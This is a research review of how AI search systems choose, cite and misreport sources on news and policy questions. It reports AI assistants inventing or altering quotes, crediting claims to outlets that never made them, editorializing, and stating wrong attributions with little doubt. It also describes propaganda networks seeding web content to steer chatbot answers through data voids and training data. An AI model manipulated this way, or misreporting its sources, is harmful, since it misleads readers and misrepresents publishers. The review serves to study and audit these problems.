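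Later training also seems to matter. Two of the models shared a base model but received different further training, and their preferences differed markedly. If later training does matter, an AI company could change which newspapers its system favors, perhaps unintentionally, without changing the search engine or the text the system first learned from.

Models also have to recognize a publisher to favor it. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% of the time when given its X handle. A ministry or charity that publishes mainly through social media accounts could be passed over in the same way, even if its name is well known.

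Other research also suggests that a source's name affects how models treat it. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied political bias in models' citations and warned that a few outlets could have a disproportionate influence on what people see. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale found that models judge the same text differently when told who wrote it, and that even the author's nationality can bias the result. If AI search systems behave the same way, a Congolese research institute could be at a disadvantage even after the search step has found its report.

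### Government first, then newspapers

Early experiments on how models handle conflicting documents focused on the content of the evidence. They found that models tend to favor the more relevant document, claims that match what they learned in training, and claims that appear more often. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) summarizes that work and considers the type of source as another factor.

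The researchers invented all the sources so that no real organization's reputation could affect the result. Each of the 7,440 test cases had two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's profession. One table might be labeled as coming from the civil registry of an invented town and the other from its newspaper. The researchers measured how much these labels changed the probability that a model would choose each answer.

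The 13 models tested generally favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured a fact with any source over one with none, and all leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation. If commercial products behave the same way, they would tend to favour a ministry's figure for rejected asylum claims over a newspaper's conflicting figure, even when the newspaper had found an error in the ministry's count.

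The models could depart from this ranking and switch to a less trusted source's claim when that claim appeared more than once. A claim on several minor websites could therefore displace an official one, which matters for anyone trying to influence the answers.

The tests used models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen, and covered simple facts about invented people and places. The ranking may not apply to a dispute over whether rent control works, which has no single right answer. The preference for government sources also doesn't match what Grossman and colleagues found in real products, where AI Overviews and Gemini cited government sites less than ordinary Google results did. This may be because the search step gives these systems fewer government pages, which would hide any preference the model has for them.

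### How a preference can arise

The experiment closest to real searching covers shopping, hotels and academic papers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web to answer 4,822 requests. For each request, a model wrote a query, received up to ten results and chose among them. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

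Every model favored some websites and avoided others, and these were mostly the same websites across models. The preferences were strong enough to make models choose worse results. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model picked only one of the two. Models picked the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favored website and the better one came from an avoided website, but only 2% of the time when the websites were reversed.

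Some of this could reflect real differences between the pages, so the researchers also swapped the website labels without changing the text. The same academic paper was 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to be chosen under a favored website's label, depending on the model. This result is the closest to policy questions, since answers about the minimum wage or drug prices often cite research. For shopping, the effect ranged from 19 to 65 points.

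Song and colleagues then showed one way such a preference can develop. They invented pairs of online stores and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. When the better product carried one store's label 80% of the time during training, the models later chose that store's product in 70–75% of cases where both products were equally good. When the better product carried that label 20% of the time, they chose that store's product in 25–29% of such cases. When the labels were evenly split, they had no preference.

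Something similar could happen with news. Suppose Reuters articles are usually more accurate than a small local paper's, so the answers rated highest during training tend to cite Reuters. The model could learn to favor the name and choose Reuters even when the local paper has the better story. Outsiders can't check whether this happened because AI companies don't publish the data they use for this stage of training.

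The models also relied more on a website's name when a page lacked the information they needed. In the test, some shoppers asked for a product below a certain price, but some listings gave no price. The models then sometimes justified choosing the favored store by saying it was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both listings, the models chose the favored store 3 to 28 percentage points less often. Telling the models that the store had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference.

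An AI search system often works from a short extract. If the extract of a think tank's report leaves out how the researchers reached their estimate, the system may judge the report by the think tank's name.

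## Can governments and interest groups get their own material cited more often?

When people ask AI search systems about wars and diplomacy, the answers often link to state-controlled media. FDD found what it calls "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about three conflicts. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, found state-controlled sources in 35% of answers on foreign policy. Most of the links seem to lead to well-known outlets that publish a lot of freely available material. There is less evidence that covert websites or paid optimization change what AI systems cite, and that evidence covers governments much better than companies or lobbyists.

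### What FDD counted

Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, FDD researchers used the ordinary chat interfaces to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 English questions about the war in Gaza, the war in Ukraine, and tensions between China and Taiwan. Each conflict had about 20 neutral questions and two reworded sets, one slanted towards each side. For example, the pro-Russian set changed "What happened in Ukraine today?" to "What happened in the special military operation today?" FDD's regional experts then judged whether each cited outlet was state-aligned.

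The 57% may not be the share of answers that include such an outlet. Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, was the third most-cited source after Wikipedia and Congress.gov, with 228 citations. FDD says the chatbots directed users to it 52% of the time, but the memo lists 171 questions, which makes 513 answers from three chatbots. Even if every Al Jazeera citation was in a different answer, only 44% of answers would cite it.

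The 52% makes sense if FDD counted a question whenever at least one of the three chatbots cited Al Jazeera, and the 57% may have been counted the same way. If so, someone who uses only one chatbot would see these outlets less often. For example, if each chatbot independently cited one of these outlets on a quarter of the questions, at least one of the three chatbots would do so on 58%.

FDD gives no figure without Al Jazeera, but its figures for other outlets allow a rough estimate. Turkey's Anadolu Agency appeared on 37% of the Gaza questions, *China Daily* on 20% of the Taiwan questions, and Pravda (a network of pro-Kremlin websites) or Russia's TASS news agency on 20% of the neutral Ukraine questions. If the last figure also held for the slanted Ukraine questions, outlets other than Al Jazeera would appear on at least 26% of all questions. Leaving out Al Jazeera could therefore cut the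 57% by up to about half, or by much less if the chatbots usually cited it alongside other outlets on the list.

FDD has a reasonable case for the label. A former emir of Qatar founded Al Jazeera, members of the ruling family run it, and the government provides most of its money. Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, classes Qatar's media as "Not Free". These ties matter most on Gaza, because Qatar helps mediate the ceasefire talks. One of FDD's questions is about Egypt's and Qatar's role in those talks, and a reader who gets an Al Jazeera link in reply should know who funds it.

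Answers to 30% of the neutral questions about Taiwan linked to Al Jazeera, but its ownership, its funding and the level of press freedom in Qatar don't prove that Qatar's government decides what it reports about Taiwan. *China Daily* is a much clearer case of state control, because it belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department.

FDD also counted citations without checking systematically whether the cited articles were misleading, and one of its main examples is weak. ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera article with a headline about Israel turning 70% of it into "no-go zones". FDD treats this as a factual conflict, but an army can declare an area off limits without controlling it, so both numbers could be right.

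FDD's list also includes China's foreign ministry and several Chinese embassies, which are official sources and not media. One of the questions was "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?", and the foreign ministry is an obvious place to look that up.

Every question ended with the instruction "Cite your sources", which most users wouldn't add. It probably makes a chatbot link to more pages, which raises the chance that at least one is from a state outlet. If 5% of all links led to such outlets, that chance would be 14% for an answer with three links and 40% for one with ten. FDD did not report a comparison without the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

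It repeated the test through developer access and found far fewer state-aligned sources. Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 45% of Gaza questions, compared with 70% in the original test, and the models cited Anadolu twice on the neutral Gaza questions, compared with 14 times.

### What Forum AI counted

In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT cited state-controlled media in 51% of its answers on foreign policy and Grok in 44%. Claude and Gemini averaged about 22%, assuming all four chatbots answered the same number of these questions.

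Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, co-founded Forum AI in 2025. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from foreign affairs specialists. Identifying state media is hard for AI models. When FDD asked chatbots to pick out the state-aligned outlets in its data, they repeatedly made mistakes, and Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns. Forum AI's model may do better. Bloomberg names China's *Global Times* and CGTN and Russia's RT as examples but gives no full list, so it is unclear whether the 35% includes Al Jazeera.

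### Loaded questions and Russian-language questions

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested how much the wording of a question matters. The study, done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, producing 300 answers. A third of the questions were neutral, a third assumed a pro-Russian view, and a third demanded material to support such a view. One of the demands was for sources on "Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks".

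Russian state sources appeared in 18% of all answers. ISD counts state media, official channels and covert sites linked to the Russian state in this category. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24% for questions that demanded support for one. The gap between 11% and 24% is larger than chance would usually produce, although each of those figures comes from only five questions.

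Counting cited domains would miss some of this material. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT linked to an Azerbaijani website that had reposted an RT article.

Maristany de las Casas found little difference between the five languages, but he did not test Russian. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) tested it in *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for a NATO-accredited research center in Riga. They collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and AI Overviews. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, compared with 9.8% of the English and 4.0% of the Latvian. In a similar test on Sweden's election, they appeared in 20.9% of the Russian answers.

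These sources did not appear more often as the Latvian election approached, so the researchers mainly attribute their presence to how AI systems retrieve pages, not to a coordinated campaign. The supply of pages probably helps explain the difference between languages. Most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model with propaganda filtered out of its training data. A Russian-speaking voter in Riga can therefore get the Kremlin's account even when asking a neutral question.

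| | Subject of the questions | Sources counted | Share of answers citing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | State-aligned outlets of several countries, including Al Jazeera | 57% (possibly a share of questions) |
| Forum AI | Foreign policy | State-controlled media of several countries | 35% |
| ISD | Ukraine | Russian state sources | 18% (11% for neutral questions) |
| NATO-accredited center | Latvian election | Sources that hostile states own or influence | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

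Some of these outlets are under sanctions, including RT and Sputnik, which the European Union blocked soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to material from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

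### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. It republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024, and later investigations found that it published more than 3.6 million articles that year.

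Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. This tactic is called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The articles could enter the text that companies use to train models, or the search step could return them when someone asks a question.

In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had warned that it was disinformation.

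They ran their own test on 22 April 2025, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They asked each question four times per chatbot in each city, for 416 answers in total. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those links came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers used them to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

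All 34 answers were replies to very specific questions, five from NewsGuard's test and five that the researchers had matched to stories found only on Pravda sites. The three questions about well-known false claims, which reputable media had widely debunked, produced no such answers. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so the system cites whatever it finds. If Pravda had changed how the models answer questions about the war in general, its sites should have turned up for the well-known claims too, although three questions are a small sample.

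Other tests also found few links to the Pravda network, with two in the ISD test and 1% of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian one. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, generated their questions automatically to avoid the selection problems of earlier tests. They found that five leading models repeated Kremlin narratives and cited propaganda outlets much less often than small studies had suggested, especially when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

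FDD's results are the main exception. In one case, Claude cited Pravda when asked a neutral question about casualty figures, while the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question included no Pravda site.

The rate is far higher when researchers deliberately look for data voids. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. In one answer, Mistral falsely wrote that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude reported the Russian defense ministry's claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation.

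GDI's 70% shows what can happen in the worst conditions, so it doesn't contradict Alyukov and colleagues' 5%. Deliberate manipulation still matters where there are data voids. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, argues that propagandists can exploit a void by spreading a story across many fringe sites. Inventing an event also creates a void, because reputable outlets have no reason to cover it until the rumor itself becomes news.

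Covert networks seem to get cited mainly in data voids, which are subjects nobody else has written about. Data voids explain citations of ordinary state media less well. In the Latvian test, state media and institutions appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a government with a large free news service can get its material cited without deception.

The Pravda network could reach AI answers indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles in several languages that cite the network's sites. An AI system that cites one of those articles for a claim from the network would pass the claim on, but an audit of its citations would record only Wikipedia.

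### Optimization for hire

Generative engine optimization means shaping web pages so that AI search systems cite them more often. It developed from search engine optimization, which tries to raise a page's position in ordinary search results. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Hannah Perry of the British think tank Demos says the industry now writes material for language models and edits discussions on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

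Being cited often in AI search doesn't prove that a publisher optimized for it. FDD describes Al Jazeera's many citations as a triumph of generative engine optimization, but its evidence is that the broadcaster has more than a million free articles and allows search crawlers. A publisher that has done both for years would benefit even without trying to influence AI systems.

Demos tested a more deliberate case, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights organization. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the EU have both imposed sanctions on it. Demos took 50 propaganda claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was using soldiers' corpses in meat products. It asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral about the claims in English, German and French.

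In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and in 52% they rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

Demos blames technical features of the foundation's pages that make the foundation look like a genuine rights group. The test can't confirm this because it didn't compare those pages with pages that made the same claims but lacked the features. Few reliable sites would have covered such lurid false claims, so a data void could have produced the same result. OpenAI also objected that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and has since been retired.

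Carl Miller, who worked on the study, fears that hostile states could adopt the techniques optimization companies are now developing for brands. He does not accuse the companies of working for those states.

Grossman and colleagues write that there is some evidence that paid optimization could work but that its effectiveness is contested, and they think their own results count against it. AI Overviews and Gemini share so few sources that a page that does well in one may not appear in the other. The links in AI Overviews also change more from one run to the next than ordinary search results do.

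This instability makes it hard for a client to tell whether the work it paid for had any effect. Suppose a trade association hires a firm to get its page cited in 30% of answers to one question, up from 20%. It would need roughly 300 answers from before the work and 300 from after it to be reasonably confident that the increase was real, and a product update in between could spoil the comparison. If the increase was real, 50% more readers would still see the association's page, though nobody could predict which ones.

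The controlled experiments described earlier suggest what might work, although none tested an optimization service. Models sometimes switched to a less trusted source's claim when the claim appeared more than once, and they chose the same academic paper more often when it carried the name of a website they favored. Public relations firms therefore have good reason to keep placing clients' messages with trusted publishers. The Muck Rack post that ran on a Seattle television station's website is an example.

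Documented campaigns on policy issues are rare, and the clearest ones don't involve companies. FDD cites an investigation by the Anti-Defamation League, a campaign group that fights antisemitism, which found that at least 30 Wikipedia editors worked together to manipulate articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The editors may not have been trying to influence AI, but the chatbots cited Wikipedia on 80% of FDD's questions. The sites posing as local news that ChatGPT cited on US House races are another case, although they promoted candidates rather than a policy.

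Public evidence shows that trade associations and lobbying firms have a motive to influence AI systems' answers about policy, and that the market for this work is growing, but it includes no measured change in those answers. Campaigns that changed them may still exist, since neither the client nor the firm has much reason to publish the results.

### Pages written by AI

Language models make it easy to publish a page on almost any subject, which helps anyone who wants to fill a data void. *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit by Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos, estimates how many of the pages cited by AI search systems were written by AI. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary interfaces. Some of the politics questions were about the effects of US tariffs and of cuts to science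 funding.

The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. According to *Synthetic Sources?*, about 16% of those pages were AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

AI-written pages were least common on politics, at 11.1% of all cited pages, compared with 13.3% on the environment and 16.3% on health. The totals include pages that the researchers couldn't read, so these shares are probably too low. The paper names the environment as the topic with the highest share, although its figures put health first, and it gives the number of politics questions as both 175 and 257.

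The 16% could also be too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it also missed 31% of the AI-written pages among those cited, and never flagged human writing as AI, the true share would be about 23%. That assumes all 105 articles were written by AI, which the researchers could not confirm.

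An AI-written page isn't necessarily false, and the audit did not check the pages' accuracy or who was behind them. Some of the pages were on *Times of India* and United Nations sites. Others were in an American government archive of journal articles, which are written by researchers, not officials. The detector can't distinguish a scientist who used AI to tidy a paragraph from a lobby group that generated a thousand pages.

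Most of the 1,754 websites with AI-written pages had only one such page among the cited sources, so there is no sign that a few operators dominate. Factually, which had 28, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". Readers who follow a citation to it to check an AI search system's answer therefore find another AI's answer.

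## Are cited sources reported accurately, and do readers notice them?

Citing a ministry or a union spreads its views only if the answer reports them correctly and readers take them in. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of AI answers about the news, most often with the sources. Experiments suggest that links make readers trust an answer more, even when the links are bad, and that few readers check them.

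### How often answers misreport the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing, and separation of opinion from fact. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a significant problem as one that "could materially mislead the user".

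| Share of answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% | 31% |

Gemini raises the averages a lot. Without it, they would be 34% for any problem and 18% for sourcing. Accuracy varied much less across systems, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of each system's answers.

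The 31% includes answers with no links at all, so it isn't the share of answers that misreported a source. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Grossman and colleagues cite earlier research that gives a closer measure, in which 25% of citations did not support the sentence beside them.

The wording of the test may have caused some of Gemini's problems. The broadcasters began each question with a request most users wouldn't add, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often used phrases like "according to" the broadcaster but linked to another outlet or to nothing. The EBU suggests that Gemini worded its answers to fit the request without finding the broadcaster's pages. Outside judges might also have been more lenient, because the journalists were judging how AI systems treated their own employers' work and the EBU wants AI companies held to account for the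 results.

Policy questions were not always harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 46% on how he calculated his tariffs, compared with 16% on why he wanted to buy Greenland and 18% on whether Turkey is in the EU. The lowest rate was 9%, for the question of how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU thinks the systems struggle most with stories that change quickly, involve detailed figures, or depend on keeping track of who claimed what. Many policy arguments have all three features.

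### Claims that lose their speaker

An answer can cite a reliable outlet and still present one side's claim as fact. When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot wrote that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. The journalist who rated the answer noted that this was the White House's explanation, which several economists had refuted. Copilot also told Czech Radio that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. An audit of links would record only the page that carried the interview.

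AI assistants sometimes attribute opinions to news outlets that never expressed them. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Hungary's Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini listed SVT among his critics. Copilot credited Germany's ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, but the claim came from a researcher at Imperial College London.

The journalists found significant problems of this kind in only 6% of answers, but the rate ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters. Some of that variation is probably because some journalists judged more strictly than others.

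An answer can also distort a balanced source by leaving out a speaker. In an answer about China's exports, Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in those quotes. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's bin collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity altered a quote from the head of the Unite union and apparently invented one from the city council.

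Even a correctly reported source can mislead if it is out of date. In one answer, Copilot accurately cited a 2023 article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC to say that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but Sweden had joined the year before the test.

### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a smaller test on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers in that test to 37% of 237 about six months later. Better subscriptions don't explain the improvement, because the earlier test used paid versions of some products and the later one used free versions. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

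The models have changed since then, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In February 2026, the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested nearly always read a correct source correctly, but the dates and figures in that test are easier to copy than an argument between a minister and an economist. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published fact checks of them, so publishing a correction doesn't ensure that AI answers will reflect it.

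The EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures shouldn't be read as error rates for current products.

### Crediting the wrong publisher

An answer can report a story correctly but credit the wrong publisher, as Copilot sometimes did in the test on Taiwan's election. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt, and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers excerpted ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, in 1,600 queries altogether.

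Pasting any of these excerpts into an ordinary Google search brought up the original article in the first three results. The AI tools nevertheless gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers.

Few people use AI search to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. The test says little about how well the tools answer policy questions. It does show problems that would affect any count of whose work they cite:

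- Some tools linked to copies. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a *USA Today* article that Yahoo News had republished. An audit by domain would credit Yahoo.
- Some links led nowhere. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had links to error pages. If a made-up address is on a real newspaper's site, an audit that extracts domains without opening the pages will still count it as a citation of that newspaper.

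Licensing deals did not guarantee accuracy. *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers whose excerpts the tools identified best. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner had a deal with OpenAI and allowed its search crawler, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts.

### Reporting without credit

AI models can also use journalists' findings without crediting anyone. In their Canadian audit at McGill University, Bridgman and Owen gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories, in English and French, and asked about the events. Web search was off, so any knowledge of the events had to come from training. For stories from before a model's training ended, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of the events. Of those answers, 92% did not name or suggest an outlet or refer to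 a source in any other way.

That figure describes models answering from memory, without searching. It is still relevant to AI search because these products don't always search, as the many ChatGPT answers without links in spring 2026 suggest. The audit also can't prove that the models' knowledge came from Canadian newsrooms. The models knew far less about stories published after their training ended, which suggests that they learned about earlier stories from their training text, but that text could include wire services or Wikipedia as well as newspapers.

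In a second test, Bridgman and Owen used developer access to query the models with web search on, asking about 140 specific articles from February 2026. The results were better for publishers, but the models rarely named a newsroom in the answer itself.

| With web search on | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers with at least one link to a Canadian news site | 52% |
| Answers that named a Canadian source in the text | 28% (from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT) |
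| Answers that named a source when asked to | From 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude |

The models can name their sources but usually don't unless someone asks. A reader who never opens the links would not know which newsroom did the reporting. Bridgman and Owen call linking to sources without naming them a design choice.

The researchers also judged how often an answer covered enough of an article's distinctive reporting to reduce the need to read it. The share ranged from 54% for ChatGPT to 81% for Gemini, and was nearly as high for paywalled articles (64%) as for free ones (70%). For most stories, the models could find a free version elsewhere. If a subscription newspaper is the first to publish an investigation into housing policy, an answer may include its findings but link to a free site that summarized them. The researchers tested Claude but also used it as their main AI tool, including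 for coding the answers.

### Answers that take a side

Sometimes the view in an answer belongs to none of its sources. For example, Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions, and 5.6% of Gemini's answers, opened with a yes or a no. At least one of the two products took a position on questions such as whether to reform immigration laws, restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, or use robots in the military.

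If an AI search system answers a policy question about meat with "Yes" and then links to an environmental group and a farmers' union, the links look balanced. But the reader sees an answer that favors one side before reaching either source. An audit of cited sources would miss this.

The measure is rough because it covers only how an answer begins, and some of these AI Overviews may have set out both sides further down. A "yes" is also less surprising on some questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, than on others. The researchers did not report whether the answers leaned towards one political side.

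Both products use Google's models and search index, so the gap between them shows that a system can summarize web pages without taking a side. Gemini's low figure may not apply to people who use the app, because the researchers used developer access and added no instructions of their own.

AI systems can also add smaller judgments of their own. In the EBU test, ChatGPT described Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The journalists found significant editorializing in 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to their broadcasters' work. A reader would reasonably attribute such a judgment to the broadcaster.

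AI Overviews can also present a claim from a doubtful source as fact. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but the only one that supported this was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Counting the citations would make the claim look broadly supported.

### Links and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults, judge search results on nine questions. Five were policy debates about gun control and crime, universal healthcare, immigration and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and taxes on the wealthy. The text came from real AI Overviews and was shown to some participants as an AI answer and to others as ordinary search results. All participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

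In an experiment by Li and Aral, people trusted the same text less when they thought AI had produced it. Adding links raised their trust in the AI version and their willingness to share it with a friend. The researchers randomly gave some participants broken, invented or otherwise invalid links, and these raised trust as much as valid ones did. Links had a stronger effect on people with less education.

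Because the participants were assigned at random, the links must have caused the increase. An answer to a policy question can therefore gain credibility by citing a think tank report that doesn't support it or doesn't exist.

An earlier experiment found that quality matters a little more. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own in March 2024. The researchers attached zero, one or five citations to each person's answers. Some participants got pages that Google returned for the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

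Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five did. Random citations also raised trust, but by less than relevant ones. A link to an unrelated subject is easier to spot than a plausible but broken one, which may explain why participants in this experiment noticed a difference and those in Li and Aral's did not.

Publishers' names may matter more than these experiments suggest. In a Press Gazette comment piece, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, Reeves (2026) argues from a survey that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. News outlets can also lose trust because of errors AI makes. In separate BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust an outlet less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

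### Who checks the sources

Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues rarely checked citations. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hold the mouse over one to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). Of the participants who were shown citations, 42% checked at least one during the session.

People had less trust in the answers they checked than in the ones they didn't. The researchers think people checked because they already had doubts, though checking may instead have caused the doubts. Either way, those who trusted an answer most were the least likely to learn who its sources were.

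Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Their actual behavior may differ, since people often misjudge their own habits. The figure also doesn't show how often they click, because someone who opens a link once a month could say yes.

Yang used what people preferred instead of what they said or clicked. Yang took the 1,534 comparisons on AI Search Arena in which both answers cited at least one news outlet and the user chose a winner. The analysis used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score s based on its features and estimates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

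P(A preferred) = e^(s_A) ÷ (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Yang tested whether users' preferences depended on an answer's length, its number of citations, the share of those citations that were news, and the political leaning and quality of the news outlets. Length was the main feature that mattered, with users preferring longer answers. Yang found no significant effect of the outlets' leaning or quality, or of the share of news.

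Yang suggests that users may not look closely at the sources as long as an answer cites some. The data fit that explanation but can't confirm it. Few of the cited outlets leaned right or had low quality ratings, so users rarely had the chance to reject an answer for citing a partisan or unreliable one. Users comparing two answers about song lyrics also have little reason to care which newspaper each one cites.

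Experts notice sources when asked to look at them. In a study that Yang summarizes, 21 expert users compared AI search systems with ordinary search engines. They complained of missing and misattributed citations and distrusted forums, blogs and opinion pages.

### Effects on opinions

An answer's sources could change what people think about a policy even if nobody clicks a link, because they supply its facts and arguments. Li and Aral used policy questions but measured trust and willingness to share, not whether participants changed their minds about gun control or taxes. Jaidka and Furniturewala's survey experiment came closer by testing whether people could tell true from false information, but it compared ways of presenting search results, so it can't isolate the effect of citing one publisher instead of another.

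A direct test would have to separate the effect of a source's name from the effect of its content. Researchers could show everyone the same answer about rent control, credit it to a tenants' union for some people and a landlords' association for others, then ask for their views. A second version would hide the names and base the answer on either the union's pages or the association's.

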